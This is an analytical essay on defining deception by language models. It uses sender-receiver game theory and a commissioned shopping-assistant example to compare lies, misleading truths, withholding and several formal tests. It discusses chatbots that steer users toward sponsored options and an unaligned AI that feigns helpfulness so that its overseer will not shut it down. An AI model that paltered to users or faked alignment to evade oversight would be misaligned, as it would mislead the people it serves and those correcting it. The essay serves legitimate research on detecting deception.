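# Defining AI Deception by What a Fully Informed Receiver Would Change

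## Lying, misleading and withholding: the basic model

In ordinary use, deception means getting someone to believe something false. Philosophers have tried to define which acts qualify, economists have studied when people gain by deceiving others, and regulators have written rules against deceptive advertising. The subject now also applies to language models, because people ask chatbots which product to buy or which hotel to book, and the companies that run the chatbots may earn more from one answer than another.

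Most definitions of deception depend on what the speaker intends or what the listener ends up believing. One could instead define non-deception by what the speaker would do if the listener knew as much as the speaker does. Someone who sells a worthless watch as an heirloom depends on the buyer's ignorance, since the pitch would be pointless if the buyer knew what the watch was worth. An adviser with nothing to hide could give the same advice to a client who had already read the whole file. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) uses the term "charade" for a message that the speaker would not choose if the listener were fully informed. Whether avoiding charades amounts to being honest is harder to settle, and requires a small model of communication.

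### A sender, a receiver and a commission

The model has two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact, called the state and written θ, that the receiver does not. The receiver begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state. The sender sends a message, and the receiver revises the prior into a posterior and acts on it. Each party has a payoff, a number that measures how well things turn out for that party given the state and the receiver's action. Sobel's version also lets the sender take a hidden action and lets particular messages lower the sender's payoff, but the simplest case leaves out both.

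Suppose the sender is a shopping assistant that earns a commission of 1 if the shopper buys the product under discussion, whether or not it suits them, and 0 otherwise. Three in ten such products suit the shopper. The assistant knows whether this one does, but the shopper knows only the three-in-ten figure. Buying a product that suits the shopper is worth 1 to them, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and walking away is worth 0. If the chance that the product suits them is p, buying is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the shopper buys only if p is at least one half.

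On the prior alone, buying is worth −0.4 to the shopper, so a shopper who hears nothing useful doesn't buy, and the assistant earns nothing. A shopper who could see the state would buy only when the product fits, which is three times in ten. Both parties gain from those sales, but in the other seven cases the assistant would gain from a sale that leaves the shopper worse off.

Commercial chatbots already face roughly this kind of incentive. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, describes travel agencies whose chatbots reduce a page of options to a sentence of advice, while hotels and airlines pay the agency different commissions. Liu presented simulated travelers with the same trip twice, once with a message from a model that had information about the commission and once with a plain factual description. In one set of 143 pairs, the model's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points. The travelers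 were language models and the cases were all near the point of indifference, so the figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots steer real travelers.

Evidence from human shoppers is stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. With a chatbot that only showed sponsored titles first, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant difference. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four readers in that group reported noticing any bias. Because sponsorship was random, it carried no information about whether a book would please the reader, unlike in the shopping example, where the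 assistant has information showing when a sale will disappoint.

### How a message changes beliefs

How the shopper should change their beliefs on hearing "this suits you" depends on when the assistant says it. A sending policy is the rule that determines which message the sender gives in each state, possibly with some chance involved. Suppose the assistant recommends every product that fits and two in seven of those that do not, and otherwise stays silent. If 30 out of 100 products fit, the assistant recommends all 30 of them and 20 of the other 70. A recommended product therefore has a 30/50, or 0.6, chance of fitting, and the shopper buys it.

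Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. It weights each state by its prior probability and by how often the sender gives the message in that state:

P(fits | message) = P(message | fits) × P(fits) ÷ [P(message | fits) × P(fits) + P(message | does not fit) × P(does not fit)]

With the numbers above, this is (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. None of the 50 products that the assistant passes over fits, so silence lowers the probability that a product fits from 0.3 to 0.

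A shopper can do this calculation only if they know the assistant's policy or can roughly infer it from experience or from the existence of the commission. Sobel calls beliefs rational when they follow from the prior and the sender's actual policy by Bayes' rule. A credulous receiver takes messages at face value, and on hearing "this suits you" becomes certain that the product fits. If the assistant starts recommending everything, a rational shopper's estimate that the product fits stays at the prior of 30 in 100, so they never buy. A credulous shopper always buys and gets the wrong product seven times in ten.

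A standard of honesty has to specify which consumers it protects. Under its guidelines, the US Federal Trade Commission judges a claim by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. Sobel points out that this description could fit a credulous receiver, a fully rational one or some mixture of the two.

### Lies, truths and whole truths

To define lying, Sobel adds the assumption that the two parties share a language in which every set of states has a message whose accepted meaning is "the true state is in this set." A message is true if the set it describes contains the true state, and a lie otherwise. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state.

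These definitions don't include what the sender wants or how the receiver reacts. Many philosophers would object, since the usual definition of lying requires the speaker to intend that the other person believe the falsehood. Sobel cites some evidence for leaving intention out. The linguists Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories and asked people which statements in them were lies. The stories varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features mattered, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

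A lie therefore need not fool anyone. The assistant that recommends everything lies about 70 products in every 100, but the rational shopper's beliefs do not change. Much the same is true of inflated sales talk and overgenerous letters of recommendation when people know to discount them. Sobel uses "deceptive" for a separate property, roughly that another message would have left the receiver closer to the truth.

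The converse case, a true statement that misleads, needs a slightly richer example. With only two states, the assistant can only tell the whole truth, lie or say nothing of substance. Suppose the assistant also knows whether past buyers rate the product highly, and that 100 products divide as follows.

| | Highly rated | Not highly rated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the shopper | 24 | 6 | 30 |
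| Does not fit | 16 | 54 | 70 |

There are now four states, one for each combination of fit and rating. Suppose buyers rate a product highly, but it does not fit this shopper. "This suits you" is a lie. "Buyers rate this highly, but it will not suit you" is the whole truth. "Buyers rate this highly" is true but leaves out fit, which is what matters to the shopper. A credulous shopper who hears only that statement reasons that 24 of the 40 highly rated products fit, so the probability of a fit is 0.6, and buys.

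That reasoning would be sound if the assistant mentioned ratings whenever they were good. But suppose the assistant says "this suits you" about every product that does, and mentions a good rating only when the product doesn't suit the shopper. Then it praises the ratings of 16 products, none of which fits. A rational shopper who knows this policy and hears "buyers rate this highly" puts the chance of a good fit at 0 and doesn't buy. The credulous shopper believes nothing false about the ratings, but mistakenly treats a fact the assistant selected as though it had turned up by chance.

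Withholding can take the form of a vague or partial statement, which in Sobel's terms is true but less than the whole truth, though some writers speak of "lies of omission." How the receiver interprets an omission also depends on the policy. A rational shopper stays at the prior of 0.3 if the assistant never comments on fit, but can infer a bad match from the silence of an assistant that recommends every good one.

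What counts as "the whole truth" also depends on how finely the states are divided. When fit is all that matters, "this suits you" can be the whole truth. Once the state includes the rating, the same sentence is only part of the truth, and the state could also include the warranty, the delivery date and the price at the shop next door. No recommendation of readable length would be the whole truth about a real product, so a usable standard has to allow some omissions, and it is hard to say which.

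### The traditional definition, and why AI strains it

Philosophers usually count an act as deception only if it is intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. Many philosophers use "mislead" as the broader term, which also covers false beliefs that a speaker causes by accident.

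The definition does not require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a truthful statement meant to leave a false impression. The remark about ratings is also a palter if the assistant means it to suggest a good fit.

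That condition is hard to apply to language models. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, observes that it is highly controversial whether present systems have beliefs or intentions at all, and that even if they do, it would be very difficult to establish which ones a given system has. Tarsney thought that methods for identifying a model's beliefs might mature within a few years, but expected desires and intentions to be harder to identify. There is not always a human who intends to mislead, either. When a campaign has a model write thousands of personal messages, some may mislead voters without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

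*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that the output alone reveals little about whether a system is deceptive. One coin flip decides whether a statement says "I will" or "I will not" trade on insider information, and a second decides whether it says "I will" or "I will not" admit it. A quarter of the time, the result is a plan to trade and keep quiet, which looks like deceit even though the silence was not selected for its effect on anyone. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that internally scores the truthful answer higher will sometimes produce the false one.

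Researchers disagree about whether to define AI deception in terms of a system's mental states. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a paper on deception under innocuous prompts, defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intentions aside and defines deception by whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form incorrect beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. Tarsney also favors looking at effects, arguing that a system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

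Forbidding false statements, which an evaluator can check against the facts, is not enough to prevent deception, because true statements can also mislead. Tarsney gives the examples of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will, and a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Language models also mislead in this way. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count paltering among the forms of disregard for truth that they look for in AI assistants. Their example is a model that describes a fund's strong historical returns but omits its high risks. Tarsney considers a partial remedy, which is to let users ask a truthful system whether its last answer was misleading. But the reader of an advertisement cannot ask, and an unwary user may not think to.

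The two difficulties make each other worse. We can at least check a lie against the facts, but a palter passes that check, and on the traditional definition only the speaker's intention separates it from an innocent remark that someone misunderstood. The definition therefore relies most on intention in the cases where a fluent, well-informed model could do the most damage without saying anything false.

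Asking what the sender would say to a better-informed receiver is attractive because it can be answered by comparing behavior. An evaluator can compare what the assistant tells a shopper who does not know whether the product fits with what it tells one who does, without first deciding whether the assistant wants or believes anything. Some of Shkolnikov's own experiments had a similar design and found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. Predicting the result of such a comparison, rather than observing it, requires some account of what the sender stands to gain. The shopping assistant stands to gain a commission, but a general-purpose chatbot has no commission schedule, so an evaluator would have to infer its payoff from its behavior.

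## The literal test: would the message still be sent?

The literal test is the simplest way to turn this comparison into a standard. It counts a message as non-deceptive if the sender would still send it when the receiver had all the sender's information, and as deceptive otherwise. We can call this hypothetical case the full-information counterfactual. A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand fails the test, because the bet would be foolish if the other players could see the cards.

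AI researchers more often define deception by the belief a system tries to produce. *Trilemma* (2026), which measures how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, counts an agent as attempting to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false.

### Sobel's charade

The closest formal version of the test is Sobel's definition of a charade, which describes how private information distorts a sender's behavior and is not meant as a standard of honesty. The sender chooses a message m and a hidden action x. In state θ, the pair (m, x) is a charade if some other pair (n, z) exists for which

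U(θ, m, x, y(θ, m, x)) < U(θ, n, z, y(θ, n, z))

U is the sender's payoff, which can depend on the state, the message, the sender's action and the receiver's action. The term y(θ, m, x) is the action that a receiver who knows the state would take in response to m and x. The left side is what the sender would get from its actual choice if the receiver were fully informed, and the right side is what it would get from the alternative. A message passes the literal test if it is not a charade.

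The inequality is strict, so a message that ties for best is not a charade. A sender can always avoid charades by choosing the message that would be best for it if the receiver were informed. This is a reasonable property for a standard of conduct, since nobody is forced to violate it. But both sides of the formula concern a receiver who knows the state, so the formula leaves out the actual receiver, who doesn't.

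In some cases this doesn't matter. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human overseer. Only the AI knows which it is. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned AI gets 1 from helping and −1 from not helping, and an unaligned AI gets the reverse. Either kind gets another 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The paper finds an equilibrium in which both kinds of AI help and the human never shuts them down. In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing its behavior alone.

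If the human knew whether the AI was aligned, they would shut down an unaligned one whatever it did. The unaligned AI would then get −11 from helping and −9 from not helping, so it would not help, and the test counts its helpfulness as a pretense. An aligned AI would get 11 from helping and 9 from not helping, so it would still help and passes the test. The literal test gives the right answer for both, but only because the unaligned AI dislikes helping and does it to appear aligned. Most messages are far less burdensome to the sender.

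### What an informed shopper leaves to choose between

Suppose the shopping assistant is talking to a shopper who already knows whether the product fits and how buyers rate it. The shopper buys if and only if the product fits, whatever the assistant says. The assistant's payoff is its commission minus any cost of the message. The table gives this payoff when messages are free, when every message costs 0.1, and when false statements cost 0.3 and all other messages are free.

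| Product and message | Free messages | Every message costs 0.1 | Only lies cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fits the shopper** | | | |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "This suits you" (true) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Highly rated but does not fit** | | | |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "This suits you" (a lie) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| "Buyers rate this highly" (true but selective) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| "Buyers rate this highly, but it will not suit you" (the whole truth) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

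A message fails the literal test if another message about the same product has a higher payoff in the same column.

### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is unverifiable, sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the sender has made no prior commitment. In the first column of the table, the assistant gets the same payoff from every message about a given product, so it has no reason to stop lying to the informed shopper, and the lie passes the test.

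Sobel proves in general that no message a sender uses in an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is a charade. When there is no hidden action and neither party's payoff depends on the message, an informed receiver's best action depends only on the state. The two sides of the strict inequality are then equal, so it cannot hold.

The reasoning also holds outside equilibrium, when the sender exploits a credulous receiver. If the assistant recommends everything to credulous shoppers, 70 of every 100 recommendations are lies, and all 70 pass the literal test.

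Sobel also remarks that a lie to a credulous receiver is a charade whenever the sender strictly prefers it to honesty. This doesn't follow from the definition when messages are free. The assistant strictly prefers lying to a credulous shopper because the lie makes a sale and the truth doesn't. But that preference disappears once the shopper is informed, and the definition refers only to informed receivers. The remark instead fits a comparison between what the sender gets from its actual receiver and what it would get from an informed one.

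Two stricter readings of "would still send it" also have problems. One lets a message pass only if it would be the sender's single best choice. In the first column no message is the single best choice, so every message fails, including the true recommendation and silence. The other reading asks what an indifferent sender would in fact do, which makes the verdict depend on the sender's habits. Suppose two assistants tell uninformed shoppers the same lies, but one also tells them to informed shoppers while the other says nothing to informed shoppers. The first assistant would pass and the second would fail, although they deceive the same people in the same way.

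Researchers often test language models for deception in this kind of setting. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compares 18 models in small two-player games in which messages have no direct effect on the points. A model tells the other player which move it will make or has made, and the study counts a mismatch between message and move as deception if it benefits the model. If the other player already knew the move, the message could not change their response. Every possible message would then be equally good for a model that chose only to maximize its points, so the lies that the study sets out to count would all pass the literal test.

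### When every message costs something

In practice, sending a message nearly always uses some resource, such as the writer's time, computing power or space on a screen. If each message lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1, the assistant has no reason to say anything to an informed shopper. A shopper who knows that the product fits will buy it unprompted, so the assistant would get 1 by staying silent and 0.9 by saying "this suits you." The true recommendation therefore fails the test, as do the lie and the whole truth.

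A fire warning fails the literal test for the same reason. Someone who runs down a corridor shouting "fire" wouldn't do so if everybody in the building already knew about the fire. The warning is useful because people don't know, but that is also why it counts as deception under the test. Silence always passes the test. A homeowner who says nothing about a leaking roof would also say nothing to a buyer who already knew about the leak.

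The result depends on whether sending a message costs anything, and hardly at all on how much. If sending is free, every message passes, but a cost of even a thousandth of a cent means that only silence does. The test can't be fixed by adding a margin, so that a message fails only if the sender would lose more than a set amount by sending it to an informed receiver. Every message whose cost falls within the margin would then pass again, including lies. No margin separates the true recommendation from the false one, because both cost the same to send.

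Charades can occur even when the sender and receiver want the same action. In an example of Sobel's, the state θ, the message m and the receiver's action y can each be 0 or 1. The receiver's payoff is −(y − θ)², so it loses 1 if y doesn't match θ. The sender's payoff is −(y − θ)² − 0.1m, so it also wants a match but loses 0.1 if it sends the message 1. Suppose the sender says 1 when the state is 1 and 0 when the state is 0. The receiver then always learns the state and matches it. But if the receiver already knew that the state was 1, the sender would say 0 to avoid losing 0.1, so the message 1 is a charade even though it is honest and informative.

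The same game also has an equilibrium without a charade, in which the sender always says 0 and the receiver learns nothing. If the two states are equally likely, the receiver then guesses wrong half the time, and both parties lose 0.5 on average. When the sender reveals the state, the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 0.05 on average. A rule against charades would therefore forbid the equilibrium that both parties prefer. Sobel notes that the charade need not arise if the two could first talk for free, but we can't count on having a free channel.

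Costly education is a more familiar example. In economist Michael Spence's job-market model, workers know their own ability and employers don't. Suppose employers pay what they think a worker is worth, which is 2 for an able worker and 1 for a less able one. A degree teaches nothing, but getting one costs an able worker 0.6 and a less able worker 1.2. Able workers get the degree, since 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 is more than the 1 they would earn without one. Less able workers don't, since 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 is less than 1. Employers can therefore infer ability correctly from the degree. As Little explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, costly signaling works because people with favorable information find the message easier to send.

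Nobody in this job market has a false belief. Yet if employers could see ability directly, able workers would earn 2 without a degree and keep the 0.6. By Sobel's definition, any spending on a degree that only signals ability is a charade. If education also makes workers more productive, only spending beyond what they would choose under full information counts. One could fairly object that the degree is wasteful but deceives nobody. Sobel separates the two ideas by using "bluff" only for a charade that is also deceptive.

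### When only lies are costly

The literal test looks most promising when false statements bring a penalty that true ones don't. For example, a regulator might fine the company for false claims, or customers who catch the assistant lying might leave. Sobel describes an extreme version called a disclosure game. The sender gets its ordinary payoff from any true message, however vague, but loses an amount K if the message is false. K is large enough that the sender never lies, though it can still withhold information.

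With an informed receiver, all true messages in such a game have the same payoff, and every lie has a payoff lower by K. Every lie therefore fails the literal test and every true statement passes. The test then amounts to checking whether a statement is true, which an evaluator could do more easily by comparing it with the facts.

Whether the test catches anything depends on K. Suppose K is 0.3, as in the table, and shoppers are credulous. When a product neither fits nor has good ratings, no true statement will sell it, but a lie earns the assistant 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The assistant will lie about these products, which make up 54 in every 100, and the lies will fail the test. If K is above 1, a lie costs more than the commission, so the assistant stops lying and every message it sends passes.

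The assistant still sells products that don't fit. For the 16 in every 100 that are highly rated but unsuitable, it can say "buyers rate this highly," and a credulous shopper will buy. With the 30 products that do fit, that makes 46 sales, more than a third of them mistakes. An informed shopper would have bought only the 30. The selective truth passes the literal test because repeating it to an informed shopper wouldn't hurt the assistant, even though it would no longer produce a sale. Sobel's separate definition of deception, based on the receiver's beliefs, does count partial disclosure as deceptive when the sender could have disclosed everything.

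Perhaps the problem is that the sender is penalized only for false words, and it would do better if it were also penalized for misleading people. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender that is penalized both for slanting its words and for the false beliefs its message produces. The model's language can't convey every feature of the state. As the penalty for slanted wording rises, the sender slants its message less but passes on more of the language's imprecision, so penalizing wording alone doesn't guarantee a clear message.

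Adding a penalty for creating misleading beliefs could well improve what the sender says to a real receiver, but it doesn't help the literal test. An informed receiver's beliefs are correct whatever the sender says, so in the full-information counterfactual the penalty is zero for every message. An assistant that would be heavily penalized for misleading an uninformed shopper could say the same words to an informed one without penalty, so the selective truth still passes the test.

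### Why the literal wording cannot be the standard

The literal test treats a message as suspect if it would lose its point once the receiver knew everything. But we should expect this of any informative message, whether it is honest or not. If the receiver already knows the state, a message about it can't improve their beliefs or their decision, so an honest sender who wanted to inform them no longer has that reason to speak.

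Ward and colleagues build this test into their definition. They say that one agent has an incentive to signal a fact to another if it has an incentive to influence the other's decision and would lose that incentive if the other could observe the fact. An incentive to deceive also requires that the other agent is acting differently from how it would act if it had observed the fact.

One of their examples has an AI that wants to prevent nuclear launches and can either give a human commander an intelligence report or withhold it. If an incoming attack is more likely than not, the commander will launch by default, so the AI delivers the report in the hope that it contains better news. The commander then acts as an informed person would, so the AI is signaling and not deceiving. If an attack is unlikely, the commander won't launch without the report, so the AI withholds it, and the definition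 treats this as an incentive to deceive. The literal test can't distinguish the two cases. Both choices pass because the AI would be indifferent between them if the commander had already read the report.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a similar counterfactual to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, a weak defender holds its ground to avoid an attack, but would retreat if it knew the attacker would not attack. By this definition, the shopping assistant intends to make a sale whether it recommends truthfully or lies, since it would be free to say something else if the sale were guaranteed. The paper's definition of deception therefore requires, in addition to intention, that the target have a false belief that the agent does not share.

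Once the message can no longer influence the receiver, the sender's remaining preferences must come from other things, such as the effort of speaking, a fine for lying or a dislike of helping. The verdict depends on these preferences, which may happen to coincide with honesty, as they do for the unaligned AI, but nothing ensures that they will. A regulator could try to ensure it by fining misleading truths even when the listener already knows better, so that the sender would avoid them in the counterfactual too. But the regulator would first have to decide which truths were misleading, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

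Selective truths were the main reason to look beyond a ban on false statements, yet they pass the literal test whenever they are no harder to say than the whole truth. To catch them, a standard has to consider how the message affects its actual receiver. *Formalizing Deception*, a forum post, does this with an imaginary all-knowing observer who shares the receiver's goals. Evidence counts as deceptive if the observer would rather the receiver made the decision without it. The observer would keep a fire warning and remove the remark about ratings. It would also remove an innocent suspect's honest admission to being the last person seen with the victim, if the admission made a wrongful conviction more likely.

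## Three repairs: regret, gain from ignorance and disclosure of the policy

The literal test changes what the receiver knows and looks at what the sender would then say. The first two repairs instead keep the message fixed and look at how full information would change its results. One measures what the receiver loses by acting on the message, and the other measures what the sender gains. For the third, we tell the receiver about the sender's policy and motives, but not the state, and see whether the message would still work. All three ideas have close relatives in the literature, but the exact formulas used here are not standard.

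### What the receiver loses

Let a(m) be the action the receiver takes after hearing the message m, and let a*(θ) be the action that a receiver with all the sender's information would take in state θ. We assume for now that this imagined receiver can make full use of the information. If u_R is the receiver's payoff, then

receiver's regret = u_R(a*(θ), θ) − u_R(a(m), θ)

Regret is never negative, because a*(θ) is the receiver's best action in state θ. A message passes the test if regret is zero.

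Suppose an assistant tells a credulous shopper "this suits you" about a product that doesn't fit, and the shopper buys it. The purchase is worth −1 and walking away would have been worth 0, so regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Regret is also 1 if the assistant says only "buyers rate this highly" and the shopper buys, so the regret test flags the selective truth that the literal test missed. It doesn't flag the fire warning, because people who hear the warning leave the building, as they would if they already knew about the fire. A homebuyer who overpays because the seller kept quiet about a leaking roof has regret, although the seller's silence passed the literal test.

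Full information means everything the sender knows, which may not include all the facts. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but sincerely calls an out ball in. A player who had seen exactly what the umpire saw would also have accepted the call, so regret is zero and the honest mistake does not count as deception.

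Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose a similar measure, but they compare the listener's result with what the listener would have got by acting on prior beliefs alone. They call a speaker deceptive if the listener would have done better without the conversation, and altruistic if the listener does better because of it. (The equation in their paper subtracts in the opposite order from this explanation.) Their baseline misses some withholding. A homebuyer who assumes that roofs are sound will overpay for a house with a bad roof whether or not they talk to a seller who keeps quiet about it, so the measure doesn't count the seller's silence as deceptive.

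The baseline matters for the shopping assistant as well. Under the earlier policy, the assistant recommends the 30 products in every 100 that fit and 20 that don't, and the shopper buys all 50. The shopper gains 30 from the good purchases and loses 20 from the bad ones, an average gain of 0.1 across the 100 products. The average would have been 0 if the shopper had acted on the prior and 0.3 with full information. The assistant is therefore altruistic on average relative to the prior, but the shopper's average regret relative to full information is 0.2.

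Sobel also considers the prior as a baseline and finds two faults with it. Some messages would count as deceptive without influencing anyone's beliefs, and in some situations the sender would have no way to avoid deceiving. Under Sobel's own measure of harm, called damage, a message is damaging if the sender could have sent a different one that would have left the receiver better off.

Damage and regret usually agree when the receiver would believe the whole truth if the sender told it. They differ when the receiver ignores the sender's messages. A rational shopper who knows that the assistant recommends everything never buys, whatever the assistant says. No message is damaging, because no other message would have helped, but the shopper misses the 30 products that fit and has a regret of 1 on each. The shopper is right to refuse the other 70 and has no regret on them. All the regret therefore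 falls on the true recommendations, even though the lies made them useless. We would miss the cause of the loss if we judged each message separately and ignored the policy.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use "regret" differently. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, "deceptive regret" is the size of the change in a listener's beliefs, in whichever direction they move. A true and informative statement could score highly on that measure while causing no regret in the sense used here.

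A more serious objection is that almost everyone would act differently with more information, so Sobel sees limited interest in asking whether a receiver would. A librarian who recommends a good book without mentioning forty others leaves the reader with some regret if one of the forty would have been better, but we wouldn't call the librarian deceptive. Regret shows that a message fell short of full information, but we also need to know what the sender gained to tell exploitation from ordinary brevity.

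### What the sender gains

If u_S is the sender's payoff from the receiver's action, leaving out any cost of the message itself, then

gain from ignorance = u_S(a(m), θ) − u_S(a*(θ), θ)

A message passes this test if the gain is zero or negative. The assistant gains 1 from a sale an informed shopper would have refused, whether it made the sale with a lie or a remark about ratings. It gains nothing from recommending a product that fits, because an informed shopper would have bought it too. The librarian also gains nothing, assuming it makes no difference to the library which book the reader borrows.

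The relationship between the sender's gain and the receiver's regret depends on how much their interests conflict. If they have identical payoffs, the gain is the regret with the sign reversed, so the gain can never be positive. If one wins whatever the other loses, the gain and the regret are equal. The assistant and the shopper are between these two cases, since both benefit from the sale of a product that fits.

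This lets the test exclude some accidents without examining the sender's intentions. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to a second submarine, but noise garbles the signal and the second crew forms a false belief. Their definition excludes the case because the sender didn't intend the false belief. If both crews want to avoid the mines, the sender's gain from ignorance is negative, so the test excludes the case too.

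The gain from ignorance can also be negative when interests conflict. Sobel describes a standard class of cheap-talk games in which the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. Under a further technical condition, the sender would do better on average with a fully informed receiver than in any equilibrium of the game. Similarly, if the shopping assistant recommends everything and shoppers know it, it sells nothing. Informed shoppers would have bought 30 of every 100 products, so the assistant's average gain from ignorance is −0.3.

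Considering both payoffs has a precedent in the study of animal signals. According to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal deceptive if it systematically misinforms the receiver and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The paper notes that one could define this last condition in many ways, including in terms of utility. The sender's benefit, which the survey *AI Deception* also requires, has to be measured against a baseline, and an informed receiver's response is one reasonable choice.

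Neither payoff is enough by itself. The travelers in Liu's study of travel chatbots were all near the point of indifference, so steering them toward the hotel with the higher commission would earn the agency money but cause them almost no regret. (If the receiver is exactly indifferent, several actions are best, and we have to specify which one a*(θ) means before we can calculate the gain.) When a chatbot with no stake in a sale makes up a glowing review, the shopper buys the wrong product and has a regret of 1, but the chatbot gains nothing.

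We could count a message as exploitative only if both regret and gain are positive. This test would clear the librarian, the submarine and the harmless steering but still catch the false recommendation. It would also clear the made-up review, so it can't replace a requirement to be accurate.

### Telling the receiver about the policy

The policy-disclosure test replaces the fully informed receiver with one who knows which message the sender gives in each state and what the sender stands to gain, but doesn't know the state. A message passes if this receiver, after updating by Bayes' rule, would respond the same way as the actual receiver.

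An assistant that recommends everything to credulous shoppers fails, because they would stop buying if they knew the policy. The 30 true recommendations fail along with the 70 lies, since shoppers hear the same words in both cases.

Some economists use "deception" in roughly this sense. Sobel cites Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who see deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior and the sender's actual strategy. A rational receiver has no such beliefs in equilibrium, so every message sent in equilibrium passes the policy-disclosure test.

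That includes some messages that look plainly deceptive. Ward and colleagues give numbers for the game in which a weak defender holds its ground to avoid an attack. The defender is strong with probability 0.9. It gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it does what suits its type, holding its ground if strong and retreating if weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the defender always holds its ground, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats.

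When the defender is weak, an informed attacker would attack and get 1 instead of 0, so regret is 1. The defender's gain from ignorance is 2. But an attacker who knows nothing about this defender except the policy expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking. They still hold back, so the bluff passes the disclosure test. Ward and colleagues classify the bluff as deception because the attacker acts as though the defender were certainly strong.

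The shopping assistant can do the same thing. Suppose it recommends 20 bad products along with the 30 good ones. A shopper who knows this still buys, so the 20 bad recommendations pass the policy-disclosure test, although each has a regret of 1 and a gain of 1. A central question in the theory of Bayesian persuasion is how much a sender can influence a receiver who knows its policy.

### Publicity in moral philosophy

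The policy-disclosure test resembles an older idea in ethics and political philosophy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the agent couldn't announce the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required that people choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know them. This rules out principles that would work only if most people didn't know about them. Sissela Bok applied a similar idea to individual lies in *Lying* (1978) by asking whether the liar could justify the lie publicly to reasonable people, including people who imagine themselves in the place of those deceived.

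Kant's version is the closest to policy disclosure because it concerns whether a plan would still work if people knew about it. Rawls and Bok are more concerned with whether people could accept it. A plan can work when known without being acceptable, since a shopper may follow biased advice for lack of anything better while objecting strongly to the bias. Kant also recognized that passing his test doesn't make a principle just, because someone with enough power has no need to hide their principles. Similarly, the assistant that makes 20 bad recommendations can publish its policy because shoppers still do better by following its advice than by ignoring it.

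### Which policy, and Myerson's safe mechanisms

The effect of disclosing a policy depends on how we describe the policy. The assistant described earlier mentions a good rating only when the product doesn't fit. "I tell you when buyers rate something highly" might sound like a fair account of that policy, but a shopper would still buy after learning only this much, and would not after learning the complete policy.

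Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes the difficulty from the position of the principal, who sets the rules, or mechanism, by which others will act and may have private information when choosing them. To conceal that information, the principal must choose the same rules whatever the information is, but may prefer different rules depending on it. Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, give the example of a seller who designs product tests that are unlikely to reveal bad features, or who leaves some features untested. Customers can learn something about the product from the choice of tests alone. Disclosing a policy is therefore meaningful only if the policy includes how the sender chooses between narrower rules in every state, including states that didn't occur.

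Some mechanisms avoid the problem because they would still work if everyone learned the principal's private information. Myerson calls these mechanisms safe. Zhao (2015), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Seller*, explains that a safe mechanism gives everyone reason to take part and follow the rules, whatever the buyers believe about the seller's private information.

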